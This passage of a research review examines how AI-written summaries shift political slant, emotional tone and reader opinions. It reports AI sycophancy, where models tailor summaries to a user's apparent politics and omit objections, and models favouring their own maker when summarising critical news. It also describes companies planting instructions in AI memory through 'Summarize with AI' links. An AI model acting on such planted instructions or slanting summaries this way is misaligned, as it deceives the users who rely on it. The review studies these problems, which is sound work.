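Of the articles favourable to Republicans, 41.2% got a more neutral summary, compared with 22.6% of those hostile to Republicans. For Democrats, the figures were nearly equal, at 34.9% and 33.3%. Because the sample contained five times as many articles hostile to Republicans as favourable to them, the average browser still toned down more hostile articles (about 950) than favourable ones (about 340).

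Xia and colleagues read 20 of the articles and their summaries to find out why. Writers often conveyed praise through positive wording, selective emphasis and one-sided quotation, which a summary easily loses. Criticism more often consisted of specific complaints about a politician or policy, which a summary has to repeat. Criticism of Republicans also tended to be an article's main subject, whereas criticism of Democrats was often a side theme in an article praising Republicans. Across the full sample, 27% of anti-Democratic articles were also pro-Republican, but only 14% of anti-Republican articles were also pro-Democratic.

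Television news has a similar asymmetry. *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (Dutta, Hosseinmardi and colleagues, 2026) used LLMs to score 408,464 American news episodes and checked the scores against trained human raters and four other models. MSNBC and CNN attacked Republicans more than they backed Democrats, while Fox News backed Republican views more than it attacked Democratic ones. The link between praising one side and attacking the other was three times as strong on Fox News as on MSNBC.

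Because the browsers summarized the same articles, differences between articles cannot explain the differences between browsers. Edge reduced the slant of 53% of right-leaning articles but only 34% of left-leaning ones. Chrome (28% and 30%) and Comet (19% and 21%) showed no significant gap. Comet reported that one article argued it was misleading to blame Trump for something, while Edge wrote that the article discussed whether Trump was responsible. In a summary of a polemic, wording like Edge's would present the author's thesis as an open question. Edge usually introduced its summaries as "clear, concise", but it replaced "concise" with "neutral" for 6.6% of pro-Republican articles and 1.9% of pro-Democratic ones. Xia and colleagues conclude that Edge may be biased.

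The direction of the shift also depended on the topic. Summaries moved left on abortion and on gender and diversity, and right on the Middle East, guns, religion and the economy. On the Middle East, for example, 45% of left-leaning articles became more neutral, compared with 33% of right-leaning ones. Xia and colleagues note that summaries tended to move toward the party that voters associate with the issue. Immigration, traditionally a Republican issue, was an exception: 36% of right-leaning articles on it became more neutral, compared with 16% of left-leaning ones.

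When the summary of a neutral article had a political slant, it was usually the publisher's. Of the neutral articles from right-leaning outlets, 9% got a right-leaning summary and 1% got a left-leaning one. The outlet's name may have influenced the summaries, or the articles may have differed in ways the ratings didn't capture. If names matter, an author's reputation could slant a book summary in the same way, but nobody seems to have tested this.

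### Why anger fades more than fear

Fear persisted more than any other emotion. Only 21.2% of fearful articles got a less fearful summary, and 11.7% of articles without fear got a fearful one. *Multi-Agent Large Language Model Based Emotional Detoxification Through Personalized Intensity Control* (2026) describes a system built to make news less emotional. Replacing words such as "outrage" with neutral ones cut measured anger by about 29% but left fear almost unchanged. This suggests that fear persists in summaries because it comes largely from the events reported, such as a war, while anger depends heavily on word choice.

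Condensing a text can also make it more alarming. Xia and colleagues examined 70 articles that expressed no fear but that all three browsers had summarized in fearful terms. Most often, the summary stated a criticism or threat more directly and hedged it less. An article about a contested primary election, for instance, became a story of "conflict" and "tension".

Training may explain much of why summaries sound calmer than their sources. According to *Why Summaries Turn Neutral* (2026), training on human feedback gradually strips summaries of intensifiers and evaluative adjectives. A model that would once have called a situation "deeply concerning" may end up stating only the facts. *Multilingual Sentiment Aware Text Summarization A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Consistency Maintenance* (2026) reports a similar flattening of tone across eight languages. Peters and Chin-Yee suspected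 that the same kind of training makes models overgeneralise, so it could make a summary's tone calmer and its claims more certain than the book's.

But LLMs can also make writing more emotional. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), models that revised people's essays increased positive language by 37% to 54% and negative language by 24% to 38%, while human editors typically changed either by less than 5%. *News is More than a Collection of Facts* (Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah, 2025) presents a method for summaries that keeps more of an article's moral framing without lowering the overall quality of the summary.

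### How far to trust a slant rating

Xia and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's ratings of slant and emotion with a person's on 25 articles and 75 summaries of them. The model agreed with the person 80% of the time on slant, 92% on stance toward Democrats, 82% on stance toward Republicans, 80% on anger and 74% on fear. Two people agreed with each other on slant 79% of the time, so the model matched the person's slant ratings about as often as a second person would.

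Most disagreements about slant were between neighbouring points on the scale. Nearly all the slanted articles were only one point from neutral, so the main result depends on the distinction that raters found hardest. However, random rating errors would not easily explain why Edge halved the share of right-leaning texts while Comet left it unchanged, since the same model rated both.

Some of the measured drop in slant may also come from phrases like "the author argues", because GPT-5.2 was told to ignore views that an author merely describes. For example, if a slanted article calls a tax cut a triumph, a summary might say "The article calls the tax cut a triumph." That summary passes on the praise, but GPT-5.2 could reasonably rate it neutral.

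LLMs also tend to overestimate how neutral a text is. In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) had nine models sort 12,000 articles into left, centre and right, with a third of the articles in each category according to the news-rating company AllSides. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched the AllSides label 48% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. All the commercial models put too many articles in the centre.

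The models were then told to write deliberately right-leaning summaries. Gemini 3 Pro rated only about six in ten of those by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as right-leaning, and most of the rest as centrist. The experiment cannot show whether the summaries had too little slant or Gemini failed to detect it. Missed slant would matter most for the browser audit if GPT-5.2 overlooks it more often in short summaries than in full articles.

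A model's rating can also exaggerate a real change. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (Chatterjee, 2026) compared experts' ideology labels for 9,830 articles with labels from GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B. Warmth or hostility toward partisan topics affected the labels of models without special training two to three times as much as it affected the experts' labels. Both models are older than GPT-5.2, but if GPT-5.2 works the same way, it would rate the softening of a few adjectives about a politician as a larger political shift than a person would.

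The topic alone can also sway a rating. *Media Bias Detector* (2025) found that GPT models associate climate change with Democrats and immigration with Republicans, whatever an article argues. Comparing each article with its own summary removes much of this problem, because both have the same topic. But a summary gives the rater less text, so the rater might rely more on the topic and rate a neutral summary about abortion as left-leaning. That could produce some of the shifts by topic that Xia and colleagues found, though not the one on immigration.

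### Studies that disagree

Other studies find more slant than the browser audit did, and they disagree about its direction. *When Neutral Summaries are not that Neutral* (Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh, 2024) tested several LLMs on 20,344 American articles and found a consistent tilt toward Democrats, strongest on gun control and healthcare. The browser summaries shifted in the opposite direction on guns.

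In *When Bigger Isn't Better*, Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026) gave 13 open models equal numbers of left, centre and right articles about the same event and asked for one combined summary. A balanced summary would have given each leaning about 33% of the output, but the centre got only 4% to 22%, and in most models the right got the largest share, up to 66%. Telling models to be fair had mixed effects and barely changed how faithfully they conveyed the sources' attitudes to the people and organisations named.

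This result conflicts with the audit less than it seems. The models had to merge several articles, which forced them to choose between them. Huang and colleagues also labelled the articles by their publisher's reputation, but used software that reads the text to label the summaries. If that software seldom labels anything as centrist, even perfect summaries would appear less centrist than the articles.

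Whether a summary seems slanted also depends on what it is compared with. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) compared one-sentence summaries of BBC stories by 27 systems with summaries written by people. The larger models framed the news more often than people did, especially in politics. In one case, the human summary reported that shops had sold donkey and goat meat as burgers, while a model wrote of a "growing scandal". The models were older, and the study did not compare their summaries with the full articles, so a summary could be calmer than the article and still more loaded than a careful journalist's version.

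In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) compared summaries from four small or older models with their sources and found that sentiment changed in about 22% of cases. For news interviews, 9% to 13% of all summaries turned a negative text neutral, and 7% to 9% turned a neutral text negative. For product reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral.

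Researchers can avoid most of these measurement problems by changing only a name in an article and comparing the summaries. Zhou and Tan (2023), in *Entity-Based Evaluation of Political Bias in Automatic Summarization*, swapped the names Donald Trump and Joe Biden in the same articles and found consistent differences in the summaries. This method can detect the effect of a name without anyone having to decide what counts as left or right. The systems they tested are now old, but the method would work equally well on current ones.

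### A calmer polemic

None of these studies used polemical books, but such books have much of what the browser summaries removed. In the audit, 72.7% of articles with a personal tone got a more impersonal summary, and 78.0% of the most engaging articles got a duller one. Suppose the book on compulsory voting contains this passage:

> Every election day, comfortable people stay at home and call it freedom, and the poor suffer for it. In the three countries I studied, fines brought the voters back, and public spending probably shifted toward them. A parliament that knows this and does nothing is robbing the poor.

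A calmer summary might read:

> The author draws on evidence from three countries to argue that fines raised turnout and probably shifted public spending toward the poor. The author also criticises parliaments that have failed to act.

The book supports every claim in the summary, and the evidence is easier to find in the summary than in the original. The summary keeps the word "probably" and the mention of the three countries. A reader who stays at home on principle might consider the argument instead of stopping at the phrase "call it freedom".

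The summary also leaves out the author's contempt for people who disagree, which might have prompted readers to check how the book treats its opponents. The most important omission is the word "robbing", which is an insult but also implies that the money already belongs to the poor, so a parliament wrongs them by doing nothing. A critic could accept all the evidence on turnout and still reject that claim, but someone who read only the summary would not know the author had made it. Adding "The author says that such parliaments are robbing the poor" would restore the claim and attribute it to the author.

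## How the reader's views and outside parties alter a summary

Two people can ask the same assistant to summarise the same book and get different summaries for reasons unrelated to the book. One may have mentioned disliking the author, or may have told the assistant months earlier about volunteering for a political party. A company whose website one of them visited may have secretly added an instruction to the assistant's memory.

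Sycophancy is researchers' term for a model's tendency to fit its answer to what the user seems to believe or want. It includes open flattery and less visible changes, such as leaving out an objection the user might not like.

### How training on approval leads to sycophancy

Developers commonly show people two answers to the same request and ask which is better. They train a second model, the preference model, to predict those choices, then adjust the assistant to give answers that this model scores highly. If people tend to choose answers that agree with them, the preference model will score agreement more highly, and the assistant will agree more often, even if nobody intends it to.

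Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested part of this explanation in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a set of human choices used in training and had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people had chosen. But no single feature changed an answer's chances of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and people also favored truthful answers. When the researchers selected answers more strongly for a high score from Claude 2's preference model, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

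The same paper describes an early experiment in which the researchers asked five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, to comment on arguments that a model had written. They then repeated the request with the same arguments, adding a sentence in which the user claimed to like, dislike or have written the argument. The assistants were more positive about arguments the user claimed to like or have written, and more negative about those the user claimed to dislike.

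In another test, users credited famous poems to the wrong poet. The assistants often repeated the mistake, for example by discussing John Donne's "Song" as the work of Sylvia Plath, even though they named the right poet when asked directly. A reader who misdescribes a book's thesis when asking for a summary might likewise get one that repeats the error.

All five assistants are long out of date, but researchers still use the test on arguments. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) applies it to methods for reducing sycophancy, such as adding a warning to the prompt.

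### Leading requests

Some users ask outright for a slanted summary. When Vijay and colleagues told models to write pro-Republican news summaries, the models added conservative talking points such as border security and the high cost of healthcare. A user who asks for this at least knows the summary will be one-sided. A question like "Why don't fines work, according to this book?" is riskier, because the user may not notice that it assumes something the author denies.

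In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured how the wording of a medical question affects a model's answer. They gave eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, abstracts of clinical trials and asked about the treatment in opposite ways, such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?" Another model then judged whether each answer said the evidence supported the treatment.

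Answers to oppositely worded questions agreed 72.0% of the time on average, compared with 76.2% when the researchers asked the same positive question twice. So the wording accounted for only about four percentage points of disagreement, and the models' ordinary variation accounted for much more. However, agreement fell for all eight models, and fell further in longer conversations where the user kept pressing the same view. People often discuss a book with an assistant over several messages, so results from single questions may understate the problem.

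Answers to opposite questions had almost as many cited trials in common as answers to identical questions. A reader who checked only the references would therefore have seen little sign that the conclusion had changed.

A leading question can also mislead a model that is not being sycophantic. In *FramingQA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) argue that models often accept an assumption built into a question and reason from it. In their illustration, a model answers yes to both "Is this a courts question?" and "This is not a courts question, correct?" They tested nine open models of up to 70 billion parameters and found that models with good average accuracy could still answer inconsistently when the wording changed.

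### Stated and remembered identity

A reader can avoid a leading question by asking for a plain summary, but the assistant may still have information about the reader's politics. No published experiment seems to have varied a reader's political identity and compared the resulting summaries of the same text. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) uses a similar method, but it compares summaries of life stories with and without the narrator's demographic stated, not the reader's.

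The closest evidence comes from commentary on short news items. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 write 450 items, each with some facts that helped the left and some that helped the right. One item reported that stricter air quality rules had led to a 22% rise in renewable energy projects and a 12% rise in manufacturers' compliance costs. The researchers then asked thirteen models for an opinion of up to 200 words on each item. Some prompts placed the user in one of nine American political groups, some included the user's opinion, and others did both or neither.

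Three LLM judges checked for signs of bias, using categories inspired by OpenAI's political bias testing. The table shows how often they detected two of those categories.

| What the prompt revealed about the user | Left out one side's facts or arguments | Treated one side as the only defensible one |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9% | 18% |
| Political identity | 20% | 30% |
| Opinion | 28% | 38% |
| Both | 39% | 49% |

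All 13 models shifted towards the position they associated with the user's group, even when the user had expressed no opinion. On a scale from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right), Kimi K2.5 and GLM-4.7 moved by as much as 9 points for right-leaning users and 7 for left-leaning ones, while Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Small 3.2 moved much less.

Models that responded strongly to a user's identity tended to respond weakly to the user's opinions, and vice versa. Llama 3.3 70B shifted the most toward a stated opinion, while Kimi K2.5 shifted slightly away. But when the prompt described the user as a committed conservative and gave a left-leaning opinion, Kimi K2.5 still shifted 6.9 points to the right. A test that varied only the opinion would have made it look fairly resistant to sycophancy.

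These figures probably overstate what would happen in a summary, because a request for an opinion invites the model to take a side. The items were also artificial, and most of the models were open or small and ran with as little reasoning as their settings allowed. The judges' ratings of political stance correlated at 0.63 with human ratings on a sample of 100 answers. But the first column of the table counts omissions, which can also tilt a summary.

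Readers may not need to tell an assistant with a memory feature who they are. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks and send an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then tested models without these histories, with them, and with short profiles drawn from them, like those assistants store.

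With the profiles, overly agreeable personal advice increased by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1, the newest model tested, showed no significant change.

The students also rated how closely explanations of political topics reflected their own views. These ratings were about a quarter to half a point higher on a four-point scale when a model had correctly inferred the student's politics than when it had not. GPT-4.1 Mini inferred the politics of 71% of the students at least roughly correctly, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so for 45%. An explanation is closer to a summary than personal advice is, but the researchers tested only these two models on explanations, and neither is current.

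Readers may not be able to tell when a summary has been slanted toward their own views. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes earlier work in which people trusted sycophantic models more and rated them as less biased.

### A paired test for identity

Researchers could test whether a reader's identity changes a summary. Suppose the book on compulsory voting discusses eight main objections, which the researchers list in advance. They switch off the assistant's memory and ask for a 300-word summary in 60 new conversations, 20 as "a progressive", 20 as "a libertarian" and 20 without claiming any identity. Someone who doesn't know which identity was used then marks which objections each summary reports.

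Eight objections and 20 summaries give 160 chances to report an objection to each kind of reader. The results, with invented numbers, might look like this:

| Claimed identity | Objections reported | Reported objections that came with the author's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive | 64 of 160 (40%) | 48 of 64 (75%) |
| None | 88 of 160 (55%) | 66 of 88 (75%) |
| Libertarian | 112 of 160 (70%) | 56 of 112 (50%) |

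Each of these summaries could be faithful to the book. But the progressive would think the proposal faced few objections, while the libertarian would see many and think the author had answered only half of them. Each would find the book closer to what someone with their politics might expect.

Some difference would appear by chance, which the testers could measure by running the progressive request another 20 times. If the second batch reported 43% of the objections, compared with 40% in the first, chance would be unlikely to explain a 30-point gap between the two identities. A reader who compares only one summary of each kind will learn very little. The testers would also need several books, including some that libertarians tend to like, to find out whether the model was fitting its summaries to the reader or just giving libertarians more objections regardless of the book.

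Two groups can also have the same total but receive different objections. If progressives heard mostly about the burden on the poor and libertarians mostly about the right to stay at home, both might receive half of the objections. The testers should therefore compare the groups on each objection separately.

In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) used a similar design for disputes between two people. They always gave the model both sides' full accounts, and changed only the order of the accounts and which side the user claimed as their own. A model that judged only the content would favour the same account each time.

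### Useful adaptation

Summaries for different readers can reasonably differ. A newcomer may need technical terms explained, while a specialist would rather have the space for details of the method. *ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) suggests that tailoring summaries in this way can help. Fifty people without medical training each read three expert summaries of health research, then three by GPT-5.2 that took account of questions they had just asked a chatbot about the research. Their average comprehension score was 9.03 with the expert summaries and 9.83 with the tailored ones. With the tailored summaries, 27 people did better and 13 did worse.

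Tailoring may not fully explain the better results. The participants could have learned something from the chatbot before they read the summary, and the tailored summaries always came last, so practice may have helped. The two kinds of summary also differed in length and style. People rated the tailored summaries higher on every measure, but their ratings barely correlated with how much they understood.

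Chan and colleagues also measured how giving five models a profile of the reader affected accuracy. When the profile was a list of characteristics, GPT-5.2's summaries met 55% of the reader's stated needs for extra information, up from 33% without a profile. But the share of claims that the source supported fell from 97.6% to 95.2%. That share fell to 92.3% when the profile was a first-person story. Adding a list of characteristics lowered the share of supported claims for all five models.

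Tailoring a summary to a reader can add information about the reader to it. *Comparative Personalization for Multi-document Summarization* (2025) found that one tailoring method often suggested adding facts that appeared in the reader's profile but not in the documents. Better methods may avoid this problem. *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* (2025) reports tailored meeting summaries that scored nearly as well for quality as untailored ones.

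### Where adaptation becomes distortion

*Same Verdict, Different Readers* (2026) describes a way to rewrite the explanation of a fact-check for a particular reader, using details such as the reader's news habits, while aiming to stay true to the original evidence and verdict. Summaries of a contested book could follow a similar rule. They would keep the author's main claims, the author's certainty about them, the chief objections, and the author's replies the same for every reader, but the reading level, the examples and the amount of explanation could vary.

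A summary of the book on compulsory voting might help a Belgian reader by mentioning that Belgium has such a law, provided it doesn't attribute the example to the author. A reader who asks only about the effect on the poor could get a summary of that part of the book. But if a reader asks for the whole argument and the model leaves out the right to stay at home because the reader seems to favour compulsory voting, the summary distorts the argument. Two readers who asked the same question should be able to compare their summaries and agree on what the author claims and what the main objections are.

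A reader's interests and views are not always easy to separate. A libertarian may want more about individual liberty, and a model could reasonably give a chapter on that subject more space. It should then include the author's reply to any objection it includes. It could also mention that it has emphasised liberty, so the reader can ask for the rest.

### Text planted by third parties

Companies have also tried to influence assistants without the user's knowledge. Microsoft (2026) describes websites with "Summarize with AI" buttons that open the visitor's assistant with a request already filled in. The request is for a summary of the page, but it also includes an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future.

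Over 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers found 50 different requests of this kind in links sent by email. They came from 31 companies in fields including finance, health and law. All were real businesses, and one sold security products. Some companies tried to store whole passages of advertising in the assistant's memory.

These instructions were meant mainly to affect later answers, so the summary the visitor saw might still have been good. The effect could appear weeks later, when the visitor asked about something else and no longer remembered the button. Microsoft gives the hypothetical example of an assistant that has stored one news outlet as the most reliable and then draws its news summaries only from that outlet.

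Microsoft did not report how often the attempts worked. It says that results varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce several earlier cases in its own assistant, Copilot. None of its published examples involves a book or a political argument, but a publisher or campaign group could use the same kind of button. An assistant that had stored a campaign group as an authority might rely on that group's account of an opponent's book. Many assistants let users view and delete stored memories, and checking these is the simplest way to find such an instruction.

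Microsoft also warns that documents, emails and web pages can contain hidden instructions that an assistant may follow when it reads them. Such instructions could affect a summary directly, but all the cases Microsoft found used links.

### Criticism of a model's own maker

The company that makes a model also has an interest in how the model summarises some texts, such as a book or article criticising the company. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, tested 21 models from seven companies on 206 negative news stories about those companies. They published their plan before running the main experiment. Judge models, which were not told who had made the model being judged, rated each answer on its tone, content and whether it left out damaging information.

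The researchers then calculated how much each company's models favoured their own maker, after allowing for differences between models, stories and prompts. A score of 1 would mean that the models were as favourable as possible about their maker and as unfavourable as possible about everyone else. The scores were 0.15 for xAI, 0.08 for DeepSeek, 0.05 for Anthropic and 0.04 for OpenAI. Models from Google, Meta and Alibaba showed no significant bias either way.

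Models' responses sometimes included doubts that a story was real, especially if it was about events after their training data ended. These doubts could have looked like bias in favour of the models' makers, but adjusting for the date of the training data barely changed the results. For each of the four companies with a significant bias, the newest model was among the least biased. Finke and Casper suggest that newer models may be less biased, or may be better at recognising a test.

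Only two of the 25 prompts were requests for a summary, and the main results combine all 25. Most of the others were requests for a judgement, such as whether to boycott the company. A judgement leaves more room for bias in favour of the model's maker, so the bias in plain summaries could be smaller.

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) found a similar bias in a different task. The researchers asked models how likely the AI bubble was to pop, and mentioned that the user might invest in a particular company. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google. The researchers warn against using the results to rank companies because they developed most of their tests on Claude models.

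In the news experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes mentioned that Anthropic had made them, and Opus 4.7 advised one user to treat its analysis "with appropriate skepticism". No other model did this. A reader who wants a summary of a book about an AI company can reduce the problem by asking a model from a different company.

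## What reading a summary does to opinions and knowledge

The errors, omissions and shifts in tone that models introduce matter most if they alter what readers believe. Several research teams have tested this by randomly assigning people to read an AI summary or something else, then comparing what the groups think or remember.

These studies usually report an effect size, d, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary. If the scores follow a bell curve and d is 0.25, about 60% of summary readers score above the other group's average, compared with 50% if the summary had no effect. If d is 0.5, about 69% do. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

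### One-sided summaries of search results

In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had 12 results in random order, of which four stressed benefits, four stressed harms and four were neutral. One group saw only these results. The others also saw a 100-word summary that GPT-4o had written from the same results, with instructions to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms.

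Participants then rated the product or practice on scales such as harmful to beneficial. They also said how likely they were to use it and whether they supported restrictions, such as limits on selling raw milk. The table shows how far each kind of summary moved people towards its position, measured as d relative to the group that saw no summary.

| | Benefits only | Harms only |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | 0.25 | 0.27 |
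| Intention to use it | 0.09 (not significant) | 0.21 |
| View of restrictions | 0.04 (not significant) | 0.23 |

Each attitude shift was about 0.4 points on a six-point scale, so people who saw opposite summaries of the same results ended up about half a standard deviation apart. Only the summaries of harms reliably changed intentions and views on policy. But in direct comparisons, the effects of the two kinds of summary did not differ significantly for any of the three outcomes, so the experiment does not show that summaries of harms are more persuasive.

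The summary's position on the page mattered little. Moving a summary of harms from the middle to the top strengthened its effect on attitudes by 0.17. The gain for summaries of benefits was 0.10, which was not significant, and position had no reliable effect on intentions or policy views.

Summaries of benefits had more influence on people who knew little about the topic. Both kinds of summary had more influence on people who trusted AI, though not for every outcome. Xu and colleagues asked about familiarity and trust after people had seen the page, so the summary may have affected those answers.

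Everything in the summaries also appeared in the results below them. The summaries could have received a perfect faithfulness score, because their fault was what GPT-4o left out. This is good evidence that omissions alone can change opinions, even when the missing arguments are on the same page.

AI systems are seldom told to ignore one side when they summarise, so ordinary summaries probably have smaller effects. The experiment also differed from a real search in that participants had not chosen the topic, could not click on the results, and saw invented web addresses instead of sources they might have recognised.

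### Summaries that nobody slanted on purpose

In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) included summaries written without any political instructions. They had 1,912 Americans read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919, in which 65,000 workers stopped work, and a series of student protests in 1968 that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments.

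Each person read about both events in one of four versions. One came from Wikipedia, and GPT-4o wrote the other three. For the default version, the researchers told the model to act as a historian and teacher. For the liberal and conservative versions, they gave it survey answers that expressed those views. All the versions were factually accurate. Readers then answered questions about related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

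| Version | Average opinion | d compared with Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.13 |

All three differences from Wikipedia were statistically significant. The liberal version moved liberal, moderate and conservative readers by about 0.2 points each. The conservative version reliably moved only conservative readers.

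The result for the default version is less certain. When the researchers divided readers by ideology, none of the three groups had shifted significantly. A small effect is easier to miss in smaller groups, but a further analysis found moderate evidence of no effect in any of them. If the average really shifted, some readers must have shifted too, so the figure of 0.14 needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

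Comparing the summaries with Wikipedia also cannot show which text was fairer. If Wikipedia's account leaned slightly to the right, a neutral summary would have produced the same result. Shu and colleagues found that GPT-4o tended to write liberal-leaning accounts of a wide range of similar events. Newer models may differ, though, and the browser audit by Xia and colleagues found that the direction of slant varied with the product and the topic.

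In that audit, browser summaries were often less slanted and less angry than the articles they condensed. Reading a summary instead of a partisan article could therefore leave someone with more moderate views than the article would, though neither experiment tested this.

### Shopping and online discussion

The largest reported effect comes from a test with only 70 people. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), Alessa and colleagues had participants read either reviews of products such as headsets and radios or AI summaries of those reviews. According to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*, participants said they would buy the product 83.7% of the time after reading a positive summary and 52.3% after reading an original review.

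The paper describes readers of the summaries as 32% more likely to buy, but the gap is about 31 percentage points, which makes them 60% more likely. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, the researchers picked examples in which the summary had drastically changed the review's framing, for instance from negative to positive. The result shows that people respond to a summary that reverses a review's verdict, but it does not show the effect of an average summary, since the models changed the sentiment of only 26.5% of reviews. Participants also did not spend any money in the experiment.

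Summaries can also affect what people write. Heseltine, Bail and colleagues (2026), in *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement*, ran two experiments on simulated social media sites. When an AI summary was present, people wrote better comments that were not systematically more toxic. But they engaged less with the conversation, and their comments were closer in meaning to the summary.

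The summary itself, rather than the presence of AI, may cause this narrowing. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) reports on discussions in which AI agents commented, mostly by asking questions or telling stories. The average similarity between people's comments fell from 0.40 without the agents to about 0.30 with them, so people raised a wider range of ideas. Unlike a question, which invites new answers, a summary sets the points to discuss, so a reading group that starts from an AI summary of a polemic may spend its time on the arguments the summary kept.

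### Shallower knowledge than a web search

The best-known experiments on learning suggest that people gain less knowledge from AI summaries than from web search. In *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search*, Melumad describes seven studies conducted with Jin Ho Yun, a fellow marketing professor, on more than 10,000 participants. In most of them, people learned about a practical topic from either an LLM or ordinary web links, then wrote advice for a friend.

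*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes several experiments. In the first, 1,104 people used ChatGPT or Google to find out how to plant a vegetable garden. Those who used ChatGPT spent less time learning, reported learning less, and put less thought into the advice they then gave, which was shorter and more generic.

Google users might have come across more information, so to rule that out, the researchers gave 1,979 people the same facts, either as a set of linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. In another experiment, everyone used Google, and the researchers compared its AI Overview with its ordinary links. The summaries led to shallower advice in both experiments.

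In a test, 1,501 evaluators rated advice based on LLM searches as less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy than advice based on web searches, according to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025). The evaluators did not know how the writers had learned about the topic.

Melumad's explanation is that people learn more when they have to find, interpret and combine sources themselves, and a summary removes that work. The participants had little reason to make the effort anyway, because their pay did not depend on the quality of the advice. Someone deciding how to vote on a proposal might read a summary of it less passively.

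### More facts than a Wikipedia article

*Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite for factual recall. In the first experiment, 193 people read a text of about 500 words on the Seattle strike, written either by GPT-4o or by experts at the University of Washington. Readers of the AI text answered more factual questions correctly (d = 0.48). The comparison favoured the AI because the researchers had given GPT-4o the questions and answers and told it to include the information.

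The second experiment removed that advantage. The researchers chose questions that readers could answer from any version, and compared GPT-4o's summaries of the strike and the student protests with Wikipedia articles they had edited to a similar length. The effect was again 0.48. Telling people that an AI had written the text made no significant difference. The gain also held across levels of income, education and digital skill.

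Karell and colleagues suggest the AI texts were simply easier to read. These texts tended to have shorter sentences than Wikipedia's and scored better on two standard readability measures. Editing the Wikipedia articles may also have made them a little less coherent, though the researchers tried to keep all the core information.

This second experiment appears to be the one that Shu and colleagues used to study opinions, since the two papers share the same authors, events, four versions and number of readers. If so, readers of the default summary both remembered more and gave slightly more liberal answers than Wikipedia's readers. Readers of the liberal and conservative versions also remembered more than Wikipedia's readers. A slanted summary can therefore teach facts well, and a reader who does well on a quiz about it may still have absorbed the slant.

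### How both findings can be true

Karell and colleagues compared one finished text with another, while Melumad and Yun compared reading a finished text with putting an account together from several sources. An AI summary could easily be a better text than a Wikipedia article, yet readers could still learn less from it than from an hour of reading around the subject.

The two teams also measured different kinds of knowledge. A quiz on the compulsory voting book might ask how many countries the author studied, and a clear summary would help readers remember that there were three. Explaining to a friend whether their own country should fine non-voters would be much harder. Readers would have to decide which arguments matter, connect them, and consider how their country differs from those three. Melumad and Yun's task was closer to the explanation than to the quiz, but they used topics such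 as gardening and healthy living, on which people seldom take sides.

The effect of an AI summary of a contested book depends on what the reader would have done without it. Someone who would otherwise have read the encyclopedia entry may learn more facts from the summary, while someone who would have read two reviews and an interview with the author may understand the dispute less well.

*Search or Chat?* (Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and co-authors, 2026) used questions on which people do take sides. Each of the 194 participants researched one of four claims, such as "Bottled water should be banned" or "Students should have to wear school uniforms", using either a search engine or a chatbot that ran on GPT-5 mini. Before and after, they listed arguments for and against the claim and explained their own position.

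Search users and chatbot users did about equally well. Afterwards, search users listed an average of 2.58 new arguments and chatbot users 2.77. The researchers also scored critical reasoning from 0 to 4, based on how coherent an explanation was and how many perspectives it mentioned. Search users averaged 2.85 and chatbot users 2.82. About two thirds of each group kept exactly the same attitude, and only 3% of search users and 5% of chatbot users changed sides.

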